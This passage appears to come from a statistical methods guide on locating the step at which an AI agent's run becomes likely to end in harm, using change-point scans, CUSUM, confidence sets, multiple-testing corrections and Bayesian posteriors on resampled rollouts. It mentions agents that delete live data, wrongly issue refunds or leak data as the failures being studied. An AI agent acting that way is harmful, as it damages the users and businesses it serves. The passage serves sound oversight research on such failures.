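Now consider a split after prefix k. Let N(k) be the number of rollouts up to and including that prefix and M(k) the number of those that were harmful, and let N and M be the totals for the whole curve. Twice the improvement in log-likelihood from allowing two levels instead of one is

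L(k) = 2 { ℓ(N(k), M(k)) + ℓ(N − N(k), M − M(k)) − ℓ(N, M) }.

The scan computes L(k) for every k from 1 to T − 1 and picks the k with the largest value. If the prefixes are consecutive, the estimated jump is at step k + 1. *Exact change point detection with improved power in small-sample binomial sequences* (Ellenberger, Lausen and Friede, 2020) credits the statistic to Hinkley and Hinkley (1970).

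Suppose an investigator runs K = 20 rollouts at ten consecutive prefixes from the middle of a run and counts 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 2, 14, 13, 15 and 14 harmful ones. The total is 68 out of 200. A split after the sixth prefix gives 12 out of 120 on the left and 56 out of 80 on the right, so the two levels are 0.10 and 0.70. The three log-likelihoods are

ℓ(120, 12) = −39.01, ℓ(80, 56) = −48.87, ℓ(200, 68) = −128.21,

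and L(6) = 2 × (128.21 − 39.01 − 48.87), or about 80.7. The same calculation for the other splits gives the last column of this table.

| Split after prefix | Harmful before | Harmful after | Cumulative sum | L(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/20 | 66/180 | −4.8 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 3/40 | 65/160 | −10.6 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 6/60 | 62/140 | −14.4 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 8/80 | 60/120 | −19.2 | 38.0 |
| 5 | 10/100 | 58/100 | −24.0 | 55.3 |
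| 6 | 12/120 | 56/80 | −28.8 | 80.7 |
| 7 | 26/140 | 42/60 | −21.6 | 48.7 |
| 8 | 39/160 | 29/40 | −15.4 | 31.6 |
| 9 | 54/180 | 14/20 | −7.2 | 12.1 |

The jump is therefore at step 7. L(k) is also large at many wrong splits, because any split that puts most of the high counts on the right fits better than a flat line. So a large value at step 5 or 9 is not evidence of a second jump. The difference between two steps' values shows how much better one fits than the other. The gap of 25.3 between the best split and the next best means that the data are about 300,000 times more likely under the best one, when each split uses its own best-fitting levels.

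### The cumulative sum

An older statistic, the CUSUM, is the fourth column of the table. It is the number of harmful rollouts so far minus the number one would expect if the overall rate applied throughout:

S(k) = M(k) − M × N(k)/N.

With an overall rate of 0.34, a flat curve would give 6.8 harmful rollouts per prefix. Each of the first six prefixes has fewer than this, so the running sum of the differences falls to −28.8. The last four have more, which brings the sum back to zero. The estimated change point is where the sum stops falling and starts rising. The first six prefixes contain 108 of the 132 harmless rollouts but only 12 of the 68 harmful ones.

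The two statistics are closely related. Let w be the share of all rollouts that lie before the split, and let p̄ = M/N. Then

S(k)² / [ N p̄(1 − p̄) w(1 − w) ]

is Pearson's chi-square statistic for comparing the two segments, which is usually close to L(k). At the sixth prefix it is 77.0. The likelihood ratio is thus roughly the squared CUSUM divided by w(1 − w). That divisor is 0.25 for a split in the middle and 0.09 for a split a tenth of the way along, so the likelihood ratio gives relatively more weight to splits near the ends.

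Worsley (1983), in *The Power of Likelihood Ratio and Cumulative Sum Tests for a Change*, computed the exact distributions of the CUSUM and likelihood ratio statistics for binomial sequences. He found that the CUSUM is slightly more powerful for changes near the middle of a sequence, and the likelihood ratio much more powerful for changes near the ends. An irreversible action may well come near the end of a run, which favours the likelihood ratio. But Horvath (1989), in *The limit distributions of likelihood ratio and cumulative sum tests*, showed that in long sequences with no change, the first and last few observations determine the maximum of the likelihood ratio statistic. A change point found next to either end is therefore worth checking with extra rollouts before anyone relies on it.

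The choice of statistic can also change the estimated location of the jump. Ellenberger and colleagues put 14 psychiatric and neurological drugs in order of approval and recorded whether all of each drug's trials had been published. The likelihood ratio placed the change after the tenth drug, while the CUSUM placed it after the seventh. With one yes-or-no outcome per drug, the data could not show which location was correct.

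### The gain from pooling

In the worked example, the jump is obvious from the neighbouring counts of 2 and 14. The scan is more useful when no two neighbouring counts show a clear jump. Suppose the counts are 3, 5, 2, 4, 4, 3, 7, 8, 6 and 9 out of 20. The largest rise between neighbours is from 3 to 7, which gives p = 0.27 under Fisher's exact test. But the first six prefixes together have 21 harmful rollouts out of 120, and the last four have 30 out of 80. L(6) is 10.0, which would give p = 0.0016 if the split had been chosen in advance. The scan instead picks the best of nine splits, so the p-value needs correcting, but multiplying it by nine still gives only 0.014.

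The reason is the variance. When the probabilities are similar, a comparison of two adjacent prefixes has variance of about 2p(1 − p)/K, and a comparison of a prefixes on the left with b on the right has variance of about

(1/a + 1/b) × p(1 − p)/K.

With six prefixes on one side of the jump and four on the other, the variance factor is 0.42 instead of 2, so the comparison is as precise as one between two adjacent prefixes with 4.8 times as many rollouts each.

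The saving is larger for longer runs. Detecting the jump from 0.45 to 0.55 required 392 rollouts at each of two adjacent prefixes, or 784 in total. With 30 prefixes on either side and a split that the investigator names in advance, it requires only 14 rollouts per prefix, or 840 for the whole curve. The scan needs somewhat more because its threshold is stricter, but it searches all 59 splits.

The two-level model assumes that the harm probability is constant on each side of the jump. If the probability drifts, the segment averages don't estimate its value at any particular prefix. The curve of a harmful run ends at 1, so the model also can't hold for the whole run unless p₂ = 1. A plateau at 0.70, as in the worked example, must be followed by a further rise. Of the two coding failures described earlier, the Matplotlib run comes close to the two-level model, but a two-level fit would misrepresent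 the SymPy run.

### How precisely the data locate the jump

Suppose the investigator places the split s steps too late. The fit then applies the wrong level to s prefixes, and each of them lowers the log-likelihood on average. For a jump of size δ that is small compared with p and 1 − p, the average loss per prefix is about

Kδ² / [2p(1 − p)].

Noise can hide this loss. Over s prefixes the random part has a standard deviation of about δ√[sK/(p(1 − p))], which grows only with the square root of s, while the loss grows in proportion to s. The loss overtakes the noise once s is a small multiple of

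p(1 − p) / (Kδ²).

This is the typical error in steps. Doubling the jump divides it by four, and doubling the rollouts at each prefix halves it.

Hinkley (1969), in *Problems Associated with Points of Discontinuity*, made this argument exact for long sequences. The log-likelihood follows two random walks from the true change, one to the left and one to the right, and both tend downwards. The estimate is correct if neither walk ever rises above its starting point. Otherwise it lies at the higher of the two peaks. Hinkley also showed that estimating the two levels doesn't change the distribution of the error in long enough sequences.

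No method can improve on this scaling. *A review on minimax rates in change point detection and localisation* (2020) gives a lower bound on the average error proportional to the noise variance divided by the squared jump size. Here the variance is p(1 − p)/K. *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (2020) shows that the probability of an error larger than a given size falls at best exponentially with that size.

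In the worked example, the two levels have an average variance of 0.15, and the formula gives 0.15/(20 × 0.36), or 0.02 steps. The scan would be off by one step only if a prefix at level 0.10 produced at least 8 harmful rollouts out of 20, or one at level 0.70 produced at most 7. The probability of either happening is about 0.0017, so the scan would misplace such a jump roughly once in 600 runs.

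Smaller jumps are much harder to locate than to detect. *Confidence Sets in Change-Point Problems* (Siegmund, 1987) gives a formula for the expected size of a 95% confidence set when the data are normally distributed and the levels are known. The set contains about 12 steps when the jump equals one standard error of a single prefix's estimate, and about 25 when it equals 0.7 standard errors. A jump from 0.45 to 0.55 equals one standard error with K = 25 rollouts per prefix. Fourteen rollouts per prefix were enough to detect this jump in a run of 60 steps, but the formula then gives a set of about 21 steps, a third of the run. With 100 rollouts per prefix, the set contains two or three steps.

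Pooling doesn't help locate the jump because, as Siegmund notes, observations far from it carry little information about its position. Distant prefixes give precise estimates of the two levels, but only prefixes near the jump help show where one level ends and the other begins. For the same reason, lengthening a historical series never gives an exact location. But an investigator who can run rollouts can keep increasing K near the suspected step, and the probability of identifying the right step then approaches 1.

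If p₂ = 1, a single harmless rollout at some prefix proves that the jump came later, so the estimate can be too early but never too late. Suppose the probability was 0.72 before the jump, as in the Matplotlib run. There is a 7% chance that eight rollouts from the prefix just before the jump would all end in harm, in which case the scan would place the jump at least one step early.

### A confidence set for the location

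To build a confidence set, the investigator tests each step as the possible location of the jump and keeps every step that the test does not reject at the 5% level. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) explains that this procedure needs no correction for the number of tests, because the set misses the true step only if the test of that step rejects it.

The natural test compares L at the candidate step with the largest L on the curve and rejects the candidate if the shortfall is too large. For most parameters, the usual cut-off is 3.84, the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. That value relies on the log-likelihood being smooth and close to a parabola around its peak. But the location of a jump is a whole number, and the log-likelihood on either side of it is a jagged random walk, so the shortfall at the true step has a different distribution.

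Siegmund gives an approximation for normal data. Let d be the jump in standard errors of one prefix's estimate. With a cut-off of c on the scale of L, the set contains the true step with probability of about

[1 − exp(−c/2 − 0.583d)]².

The probability is squared because both random walks must stay low enough. With the chi-square cut-off c = 3.84, it is only about 81% for d = 0.7, 84% for d = 1 and 91% for d = 2. Reaching 95% requires a cut-off of about 6.5 for d = 0.7, 6.2 for d = 1 and 5.0 for d = 2. The chi-square cut-off therefore makes the set too small precisely when the location is uncertain.

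The second series of counts shows the difference. Siegmund's first approximation for unknown levels estimates d separately at each candidate step.

| Jump at step | L | Shortfall | Chi-square cut-off | Siegmund's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.2 | reject | reject |
| 5 | 4.6 | 5.3 | reject | keep, narrowly |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.0 | reject | keep |
| 7 | 10.0 | 0 | keep | keep |
| 8 | 7.1 | 2.8 | keep | keep |
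| 9 | 3.6 | 6.4 | reject | reject |
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 | reject | reject |

Both methods also reject steps 2 and 3. The investigator would read two steps of the transcript using the chi-square cut-off and four using the better approximation. Step 5 is borderline (p ≈ 0.06), and the approximation is rough with only ten prefixes. For such cases Siegmund recommends simulation or an exact calculation.

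His exact method removes the unknown levels by conditioning on the segment totals. If the jump really was at the candidate step, all rollouts before it had the same harm probability, so every way of distributing the harmful ones among them is equally likely. The same holds for the rollouts after it. For binomial counts, the investigator can therefore carry out the test by shuffling:

1. Split the rollouts at the candidate step and shuffle the harmful and harmless outcomes within each side.
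2. Recount the harmful rollouts at each prefix and find the largest L on the shuffled curve.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and keep the candidate if the shuffled maximum is at least as large as the observed one in more than 5% of the shuffles.

Shuffling doesn't change either total, so L at the candidate step stays the same. The method needs no new agent rollouts and doesn't require a large K, but it depends on the constant-level model being correct.

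A confidence set built this way can have gaps. Siegmund analysed 190 intervals between fatal accidents in British coal mines from 1851 to 1962 and estimated that accidents became rarer after the 124th interval, in 1890. His 90% joint set for the location and the size of the change contains locations 115 to 130, 132 and 133, but not 131. An investigator who prefers an unbroken range can use a modified version with almost the same expected size. A range of fixed width either side of the estimate is a poor choice because at high confidence levels it is about twice as long as the likelihood-ratio set.

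### Bootstrap and multiscale methods

A parametric bootstrap treats the fitted levels and location as true, draws new binomial counts from them, and runs the scan on each simulated curve. The spread of the estimated locations indicates how uncertain the original estimate is. The method is easy to program and extends to unequal numbers of rollouts per prefix. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) notes that bootstrap methods generally have no finite-sample guarantee and can take a lot of computation. Computation is hardly a concern here, because drawing binomial counts takes very little of it compared with running an agent, but the lack of a guarantee matters for small jumps. The scan picks the split that makes the two sides look most different, so the fitted jump tends to be too large. Simulations based on it then understate the uncertainty in the location, so shuffling is safer where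 the two-level model holds.

Some recent methods drop the binomial assumption. *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (2025) constructs a confidence set for the location of a single change. The set is valid in finite samples under minimal assumptions about the distributions on either side. This generality is of little use for harm curves, since counts from independent yes-or-no rollouts with a common probability are binomial by construction.

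The assumption of exactly one jump is more doubtful, and Frick, Munk and Sieling (2013), in *Multiscale Change-Point Inference*, avoid it. Their method, SMUCE (simultaneous multiscale change-point estimator), looks for the step function with the fewest jumps that is compatible with the data at every scale. To check a candidate function, it takes every interval on which the function is flat and tests whether the counts there fit that level. If G is twice the log-likelihood ratio between the best level for the interval and the proposed one, the function passes when

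√G − √[2 log(eT/length)] ≤ q

on all of these intervals, where e is 2.718 and length is the number of prefixes in the interval. The second term compensates for the fact that there are many more short intervals than long ones, and so more chances for a short one to look unusual.

In the first series, a flat curve at 0.34 gives a value of 6.56 − 1.96 = 4.60 on the last four prefixes, and the best flat level only reduces the largest value to about 4.5. With levels of 0.10 and 0.70 and a jump at step 7, no interval gives a value above zero. SMUCE therefore reports one change point for any threshold q between 0 and 4.5.

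The threshold controls the probability of reporting too many change points. The estimated number of jumps is the smallest number among the step functions that pass. The passing functions with that many jumps form a confidence set for the curve, which gives a band for the harm probability, and the range of positions each jump takes among them gives an interval for its location. A matching guarantee against missing a jump requires assuming a minimum size for the jumps and a minimum length for the flat stretches, because no method can find arbitrarily small or brief changes.

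The main weakness for harm curves is that the series are short. The guarantee against too many change points holds at any sample size for normal data, but only in the limit of long series for binomial data. Frick and colleagues report that convergence is slow and that a finite-sample correction helps even with a few thousand observations. A curve with 60 prefixes is far from that limit. Simulating binomial curves with the same T and K is a sensible way to check the threshold, particularly where the harm probability is close to 0 or 1 and the distribution of counts is furthest from normal.

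## False change points from testing many steps and many runs

An investigator who searches sixty steps for the largest rise will find a large one even if the harm probability never changed. Suppose p = 0.3 at all 60 prefixes of a run, with K = 8 rollouts at each. The standard error of a one-step difference is √(2 × 0.21/8), or about 0.23. The largest of 59 independent normal values averages about 2.3 standard errors, which puts the largest of the run's 59 differences near 0.53. The exact binomial calculation gives 0.52. At least one step appears to raise the risk by 0.5 or more in about 80% of such runs, and by 0.625 or more in about 30%.

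More rollouts shrink the problem slowly.

| K | Standard error of a one-step difference | Average largest rise on a flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The observed rise at any given step is right on average, but the largest observed rise across all steps tends to be too large. The step with the largest rise is often one where the estimate before it happened to be low, the estimate after it happened to be high, or both. This also happens when there is a real jump, because the largest observed rise is never smaller than the observed rise at the true step. Its average is therefore at least as large as the true jump, and usually larger.

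Shen and colleagues had this problem in their coding study. They gave extra rollouts to the two ends of the largest drop in each curve, and the drop often shrank. In only 13 of the 47 curves did the largest drop in the final fit have at least 32 rollouts at both ends. In the other 34, the largest drop was now one that had started out smaller and had not received the extra rollouts. The fresh attempts at 13 runs described earlier were part of a larger test of 240 fresh attempts. Of these, 39% succeeded, compared with the 45% estimated from the original attempts. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.15 to +0.04, so chance could explain it, but a shortfall is also what we would expect from selection.

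### Correcting for the number of steps

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. With 59 one-step comparisons, a step counts as a jump only if its p-value is below 0.05/59, or 0.00085. The chance of any false alarm on the whole curve is then at most 5%. This bound holds however the tests depend on one another, and here they do, because neighbouring comparisons share a prefix. For example, an unusually low count at prefix 20 makes the rise from 19 to 20 look smaller and the rise from 20 to 21 look larger.

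Like the Bonferroni correction, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, and it always rejects at least as many hypotheses. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/59, the next with 0.05/58, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The smallest p-value has the same threshold under both methods, so Holm's method helps only when a curve may contain several jumps.

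With eight rollouts per prefix, a two-sided Fisher test meets the corrected threshold only if none of the eight rollouts before the step is harmful and all eight after it are. Detecting a jump from 0.10 to 0.40 at a level of 0.05/59 takes about 71 rollouts per prefix by the power formula given earlier, compared with 32 for a step chosen in advance. For 60 prefixes, that is 4,260 rollouts instead of 1,920.

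### Calibrating the scan

The scan pools the prefixes on either side of each split and takes the maximum of L over all splits. For a single split chosen in advance, the 5% threshold for L is 3.84. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* points out that such a threshold may no longer control the false-alarm rate when it is applied to the maximum of a scan. The investigator should instead calibrate the threshold against the maxima from scans of series with no change.

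An investigator can do this calibration by simulation:

1. Estimate one harm probability from all the rollouts together.
2. Draw a binomial count at each prefix with that probability and the same number of rollouts as the real curve had there.
3. Run the scan on the simulated counts and record the largest L.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the value that 5% of the maxima exceed.

For 60 prefixes, this threshold is about 9 under a normal approximation. A Bonferroni correction over the 59 splits would give 11.1, which is stricter than necessary because neighbouring splits use almost the same data and so rarely produce separate false alarms.

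In the earlier example, detecting a jump from 0.45 to 0.55 in the middle of a 60-prefix run took 14 rollouts per prefix when the split was chosen in advance. Raising the threshold to 9 increases that to about 25 per prefix, or 1,500 in total. Testing adjacent prefixes with a Bonferroni correction would take about 870 per prefix. The scan's advantage shrinks if the jump comes late. If only three prefixes follow the jump, the scan needs about 130 rollouts per prefix.

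The simulation has to copy how the investigator collected the data. If the investigator added rollouts wherever neighbouring estimates differed by 0.25, the simulation has to do the same for each simulated curve, because sampling more where a change looks likely affects how large the maximum can get.

Shuffling avoids estimating p. If the curve is flat and the rollouts are independent, every way of distributing the harmful outcomes among the prefixes is equally likely. The investigator can therefore shuffle all the outcomes across the whole curve, keeping the number of rollouts at each prefix fixed, and recompute the largest L. (The shuffle used to build a confidence set for the location stays within each side of a candidate split.) *Single Change-Point Detection via Energy Distance with Application to Genomic Data* (2026) repeats its search on each shuffled series and uses the 95th percentile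 of the maxima as the threshold for a 5% test. This calibration doesn't rely on a large sample, but it fails if the rollouts share random numbers across prefixes or if the number of rollouts at a prefix depended on earlier results.

*Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams* (2020) studies a related problem, testing whether any of many data streams has an average that stands out, given several observations per stream. Shuffling the observations keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level, but it can't work with one observation per stream, because rearranging single values leaves their maximum unchanged. An investigator with one rollout per prefix who looked only for the highest prefix would have the same problem. A scan depends on the order of the outcomes, so shuffling still changes its result.

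If b of w random shuffles give a maximum at least as large as the real one, the p-value to report is (b + 1)/(w + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) derives this formula and the conditions under which it is exact. Many programs report b/w instead. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that this usually understates the p-value by about 1/w and can make it exactly zero, in which case it stays zero after any correction for multiple tests. The smallest p-value that w shuffles can give is 1/(w + 1), as *High-dimensional Change-point Detection Using Generalized Homogeneity Metrics* (2021) notes. A Bonferroni correction over 100 runs requires p-values as small as 0.0005, and so at least 1,999 shuffles per run. These shuffles take very little compute because they reuse the existing rollouts.

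These corrections all protect against one error, finding a change on a flat curve. They are therefore suitable for a stretch of a run that might be flat, but not for a whole harmful run, whose curve has to rise to 1 somewhere.

### Rules that take the first or last significant step

Shen and colleagues define the "onset" of a failure as the first step at which a one-sided Fisher test finds a drop in the success probability with p below 0.05. They do not correct for the number of steps. On 500 synthetic flat curves, their procedure reported an onset in 19%. They conclude that their estimator does not produce false drops more often than its nominal error rate. This fits their separate measure of a detected drop, which was positive for 3% of the flat curves, but not the onset.

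The false-alarm rate would be even higher if Fisher's test were less conservative with small counts. At p = 0.3 and K = 8, a single one-sided test at the 5% level gives a false alarm only 1.4% of the time, but the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% over fifteen such comparisons and about 57% when all 60 prefixes are measured.

Taking the *first* significant step makes matters worse, because one early false alarm hides a real jump later. If the harm probability stays at 0.3 until a jump at step 50, the rule has about an even chance of reporting an earlier step instead. Shen and colleagues could fix this simply by lowering the threshold for p until only 5% of the 500 flat curves produced an onset.

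Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, picks the latest step instead. The examples are closer to harm, such as a support agent that wrongly issues a refund or leaks data. For each step, Shah's program redraws that step and all later ones, as in Mahale's toy run, and estimates how much this lowers the chance of the bad outcome. It then attributes the outcome to the last step whose confidence interval for this effect excludes zero. Shah describes no correction for the number of steps.

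False alarms under this rule move the blamed step later. If harm is certain by some point, every later rollout is harmful and sampling adds no noise. But if a language model scores the outcomes and occasionally marks a harmful rollout as harmless, harm can seem avoidable at any of the remaining steps. Shah recognises that such judges add noise and prefers fixed scoring rules. The test of the blame rule used a synthetic run of three steps, and the rule found the right one. With so few steps to search, the test is little evidence of error rates over sixty steps.

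### Why the same rollouts cannot confirm a step

Carrington and Fearnhead (2024) explain in *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance* that testing for a change with the same data that located it biases the test and can make its p-values too small. This problem arises when a search picks out a step and the same data are then used to test the two prefixes around it.

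Pooling new rollouts with the old ones reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Take the flat curve with p = 0.3, and suppose the largest estimated rise at K = 8 is 0.5. The investigator runs 24 more rollouts at each of the two prefixes and pools all 32. The new rollouts show no rise on average, but the old ones make up a quarter of the total, so the pooled estimate still averages a rise of 0.125. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would then detect this non-existent jump about 26% of the time. Shen and colleagues' confirmation stage also pools old and new rollouts, raising each end of the largest drop to 32 rollouts, including the eight or so used to select it.

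Analysing only the new rollouts removes the bias, because they weren't used to choose the step. An ordinary test on them has its stated error rate, and the difference between the two new fractions is an unbiased estimate of the size of the jump. Only one test is run, so no correction for multiple testing is needed. Testing for a jump from 0.10 to 0.40 takes 32 new rollouts at each of the two prefixes, or 64 altogether. Including a first pass with eight rollouts at each of the 60 prefixes, the total is 544, compared with 4,260 for the Bonferroni approach.

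The saving depends on the first pass finding the right step. With eight rollouts per prefix, a scan finds the exact step of a jump this size about two times in three when the jump is well inside the run. If the estimate is one step off, both fresh batches lie on the same side of the jump and the test misses it. A safer plan is to run the fresh rollouts at the two ends of the confidence set for the location. For example, if the set contains steps 21 to 24, the investigator compares prefix 20 with prefix 24. A positive result then means the risk rose somewhere in those four steps, a weaker claim but one the data can support. The investigator also has to choose the number of fresh rollouts beforehand, because adding more until the result becomes significant is another way of testing many times.

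*Repairs for Whom? (2026)*, a study of how to choose repairs for failed agent runs, also scores the selected repair only on rollouts not used to select it. To measure uncertainty, it resamples the runs and repeats every selection and evaluation on each resample, so the intervals include uncertainty about which repair would have been selected.

### Post-selection inference

Analysts of historical series can't collect fresh data, so statisticians have found ways to test a change on the same series that suggested it. Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019) replace the usual p-value with a conditional one in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*. It measures how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear if there were no real change nearby, counting only data sets that would lead the algorithm to pick the same location.

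To compute it, they take the observations in a window on each side of the estimated change and imagine moving the two groups closer together or further apart, leaving everything else alone. They then find all the differences for which the algorithm would still have picked the same location. In one of their examples the observed difference is 1 in absolute value, and the algorithm picks the location whenever the difference is at least 0.2. The p-value is therefore

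Pr(difference ≥ 1) / Pr(difference ≥ 0.2),

where both probabilities assume no change and count differences in either direction. Smaller differences drop out of the comparison because the investigator would never have tested them. If the standard error were 0.4, say, the ordinary p-value would be 0.012 and the conditional one 0.020.

In a simulated series of 2,000 observations with no change, Jewell and colleagues located 50 change points and tested each one. The conditional tests controlled the false-alarm rate, but ordinary z-tests did not. They also tried using the odd-numbered observations to locate changes and the even-numbered ones to test them. This split is valid, but it detects fewer changes because only half the data are used to locate them.

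The conditional approach loses some power, and the loss depends on how much the calculation holds fixed. Of 38 estimated changes in a stretch of human chromosome data, 15 were significant at the 5% level under a version closely related to earlier work, and 25 to 27 were significant under the less restrictive versions. *Improving Power by Conditioning on Less in Post-selection Inference for Changepoints* (2023) reduces the conditioning further.

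For harm curves, testing a candidate step on fresh rollouts is usually better than post-selection inference. The conditional p-values used in post-selection inference assume independent normal errors with a common variance that the analyst knows or can estimate well. The fraction of harmful rollouts out of eight is far from normal when p is near 0 or 1, and its variance changes with p. Post-selection inference also needs a separate derivation for each search algorithm, whereas a test on fresh rollouts is valid however the investigator found the step, including by reading the transcript. Post-selection inference is still useful when nobody can run the agent any more, for example because the provider has withdrawn the model or only the published counts survive.

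### Collections of runs

Studies of many runs repeat the whole search for each run. If Shen and colleagues' 47 curves had all been flat, the 19% rate means their onset rule would have produced about nine false onsets.

A calibrated scan gives one p-value per run, which already accounts for the number of steps. Suppose an investigator tests 100 runs at the 5% level, 10 of them contain a real jump, and the test detects 80% of those. The investigator should expect 8 true findings and 4.5 false ones, so about 36% of the reported jumps would be false. Bonferroni or Holm corrections would limit the chance of any false finding among the 100 runs. This is the right standard if each finding might lead to blame or an expensive fix, but it would cause the test to miss many real jumps.

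The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it at or below a chosen level. For a level of 0.05, the procedure sorts the m p-values and finds the largest rank i for which the i-th smallest is at most 0.05 × i/m. Every run up to that rank counts as a finding. For example, suppose ten runs give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03, with the other five above 0.2. The first four runs count as findings, because the fourth p-value is below its threshold of 0.02 and all later ones are above theirs.

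| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0056 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.0063 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.0071 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0083 |

There are five findings without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg, and two with Holm. A survey of where agents tend to go wrong can tolerate a few false entries, so Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, suits it better than Holm. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of how tool interfaces affect agents, uses Holm across its seven main comparisons and Benjamini–Hochberg for multiple comparisons within single models.

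If several runs of one task each have their own rollouts, the noise in one run's curve is independent of the noise in another's, and each run's p-values remain valid. But an agent that tries to fix the same bug three times may make the same mistake each time. Three jumps from one task are then weaker evidence about agents in general than three jumps from different tasks.

In Shen and colleagues' results, 132 (81%) of the 162 steps that language models marked as the first mistake came after the largest drop or at a step with no drop. Treating the 162 labels as independent gives a 95% interval of 75% to 87%. Resampling whole tasks, so that all the labels from a task stay together, gives 70% to 92%, which is nearly twice as wide. The 162 labels therefore carry about as much information as 48 independent ones, which is close to the number of runs.

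For the same reason, the steps of a run can't be treated as separate cases. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which compares ways of repairing failures in multi-agent systems, counts each original failure at most once per method and does not count internal steps, calls or technical retries as independent samples.

### Choices that multiply the tests

The number of tests is often larger than it looks, because an investigator may try several versions of the analysis and report only one. Harm could mean the loss of live data or any attempt to delete it. A step could be a tool call, a message or a sentence. The detector could be a likelihood-ratio scan, a CUSUM or a comparison of neighbours. Those options alone give 18 analyses. If the analyses were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on a flat curve would be 60%. They share most of their data, so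 the true chance is lower but still well above 5%.

*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* treats such choices as part of the search. If the investigator lists the options beforehand, a Bonferroni correction over the calibrated scan p-values is valid, though it may be too strict because it ignores the overlap between options. Repeating the whole search with every option on each shuffled data set accounts for that overlap. With two definitions of harm, this means scoring each rollout under both and shuffling the two scores as a pair.

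Choosing one analysis in advance is simpler. Before running the rollouts, the investigator should write down the definition of harm and how to score it, what counts as a step, which prefixes to examine and with how many rollouts, the detector and its threshold, and the size of the fresh confirmation sample. The plan also needs a rule for rollouts that crash, since dropping them selectively can change the estimated probability of harm. If some of these choices require trial and error, the investigator can experiment on a different run. A fresh sample protects against a step that stood out by chance, but the investigator could still pick a favourable definition of harm after seeing the sample's results.

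Recent agent studies do some of this. Shen and colleagues fixed their estimator's settings before the first run and selected the runs before seeing any curve, but they disclose that they added one of the four judge models after a first look at six runs. *Callability Is Not Operability* fixed its analysis plan before anyone inspected the combined results but did not register it publicly. The plan behind *Repairs for Whom?* also has no independent timestamp, but the paper reports the status of every analysis. Where it added a statistical correction after running the planned tests, it checked that the uncorrected intervals led to the same decisions.

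## Bayesian models and models with several change points

A Bayesian analysis of the two-level model gives each step a probability that the jump occurred there. If the investigator includes a flat curve among the possibilities, the analysis also gives a probability that there was no jump.

### The posterior for one jump

The investigator starts with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity. For an unknown probability, the usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has mean a/(a + b) and gets narrower as a + b grows. Under Beta(1, 1), every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

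The two levels p₁ and p₂ matter here only as a means of finding the location, so the investigator averages the likelihood over their priors. For a stretch with m harmful rollouts out of n, the average is

W(n, m) = B(a + m, b + n − m) / B(a, b),

where B is the Beta function. With a = b = 1 this is m!(n − m)!/(n + 1)!. Using M(k) and N(k) as before for the harmful rollouts and all rollouts up to prefix k, the ratio

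R(k) = W(N(k), M(k)) × W(N − N(k), M − M(k)) / W(N, M)

compares a jump after prefix k with a flat curve. If all splits are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the jump is at step k + 1, given that there is one, is R(k) divided by the sum of all the R values. Let π be the prior probability of a flat curve and R̄ the average of R(k) over the splits. The posterior probability of a flat curve is then

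π / [π + (1 − π)R̄].

The average R̄ is the Bayes factor in favour of a jump. The table applies these formulas to the earlier series with the less obvious jump, which had 3, 5, 2, 4, 4, 3, 7, 8, 6 and 9 harmful rollouts out of 20.

| Jump at step | R | Probability, given a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.47 | 4.0% |
| 6 | 2.91 | 7.8% |
| 7 | 22.0 | 59.1% |
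| 8 | 5.97 | 16.0% |
| 9 | 1.20 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 2.03 | 5.5% |

Step 7 is again the most probable location, but if there was a jump, there is a 41% chance that it came at another step. The smallest set of steps with at least 95% of the probability runs from 5 to 10, compared with 5 to 8 for Siegmund's approximation. The extra steps are near the end because the averaging penalises a level less when there are few rollouts to estimate it from.

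R̄ is 4.1, so an investigator who began with even odds would still give a flat curve a probability of 19%. The scan's corrected p-value of 0.014 seemed more decisive, but the two numbers measure different things. The p-value is the chance that a flat curve would produce a maximum at least this large. The Bayes factor compares the flat curve with an average over all the jumps the prior allows, including many large ones that fit these counts badly.

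The posterior therefore depends on the priors. An investigator who began 80% sure of a flat curve would end at 49%. *Bagel* (2026), a paper on detecting changes as data arrive, notes that the prior on a change also affects which sizes and types of change the method can detect. As with the scan, a flat curve is a sensible alternative only for part of a harmful run. Another possible alternative is a straight line, which *Detection of trend changes in time series using Bayesian inference* (2011) compares with its change-point model.

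The posterior does have one practical advantage over the shuffling tests. The formulas above still apply if an investigator adds rollouts where the early results look interesting, because the likelihood doesn't depend on why the investigator ran them.

### Merck's detector for errors in mathematics

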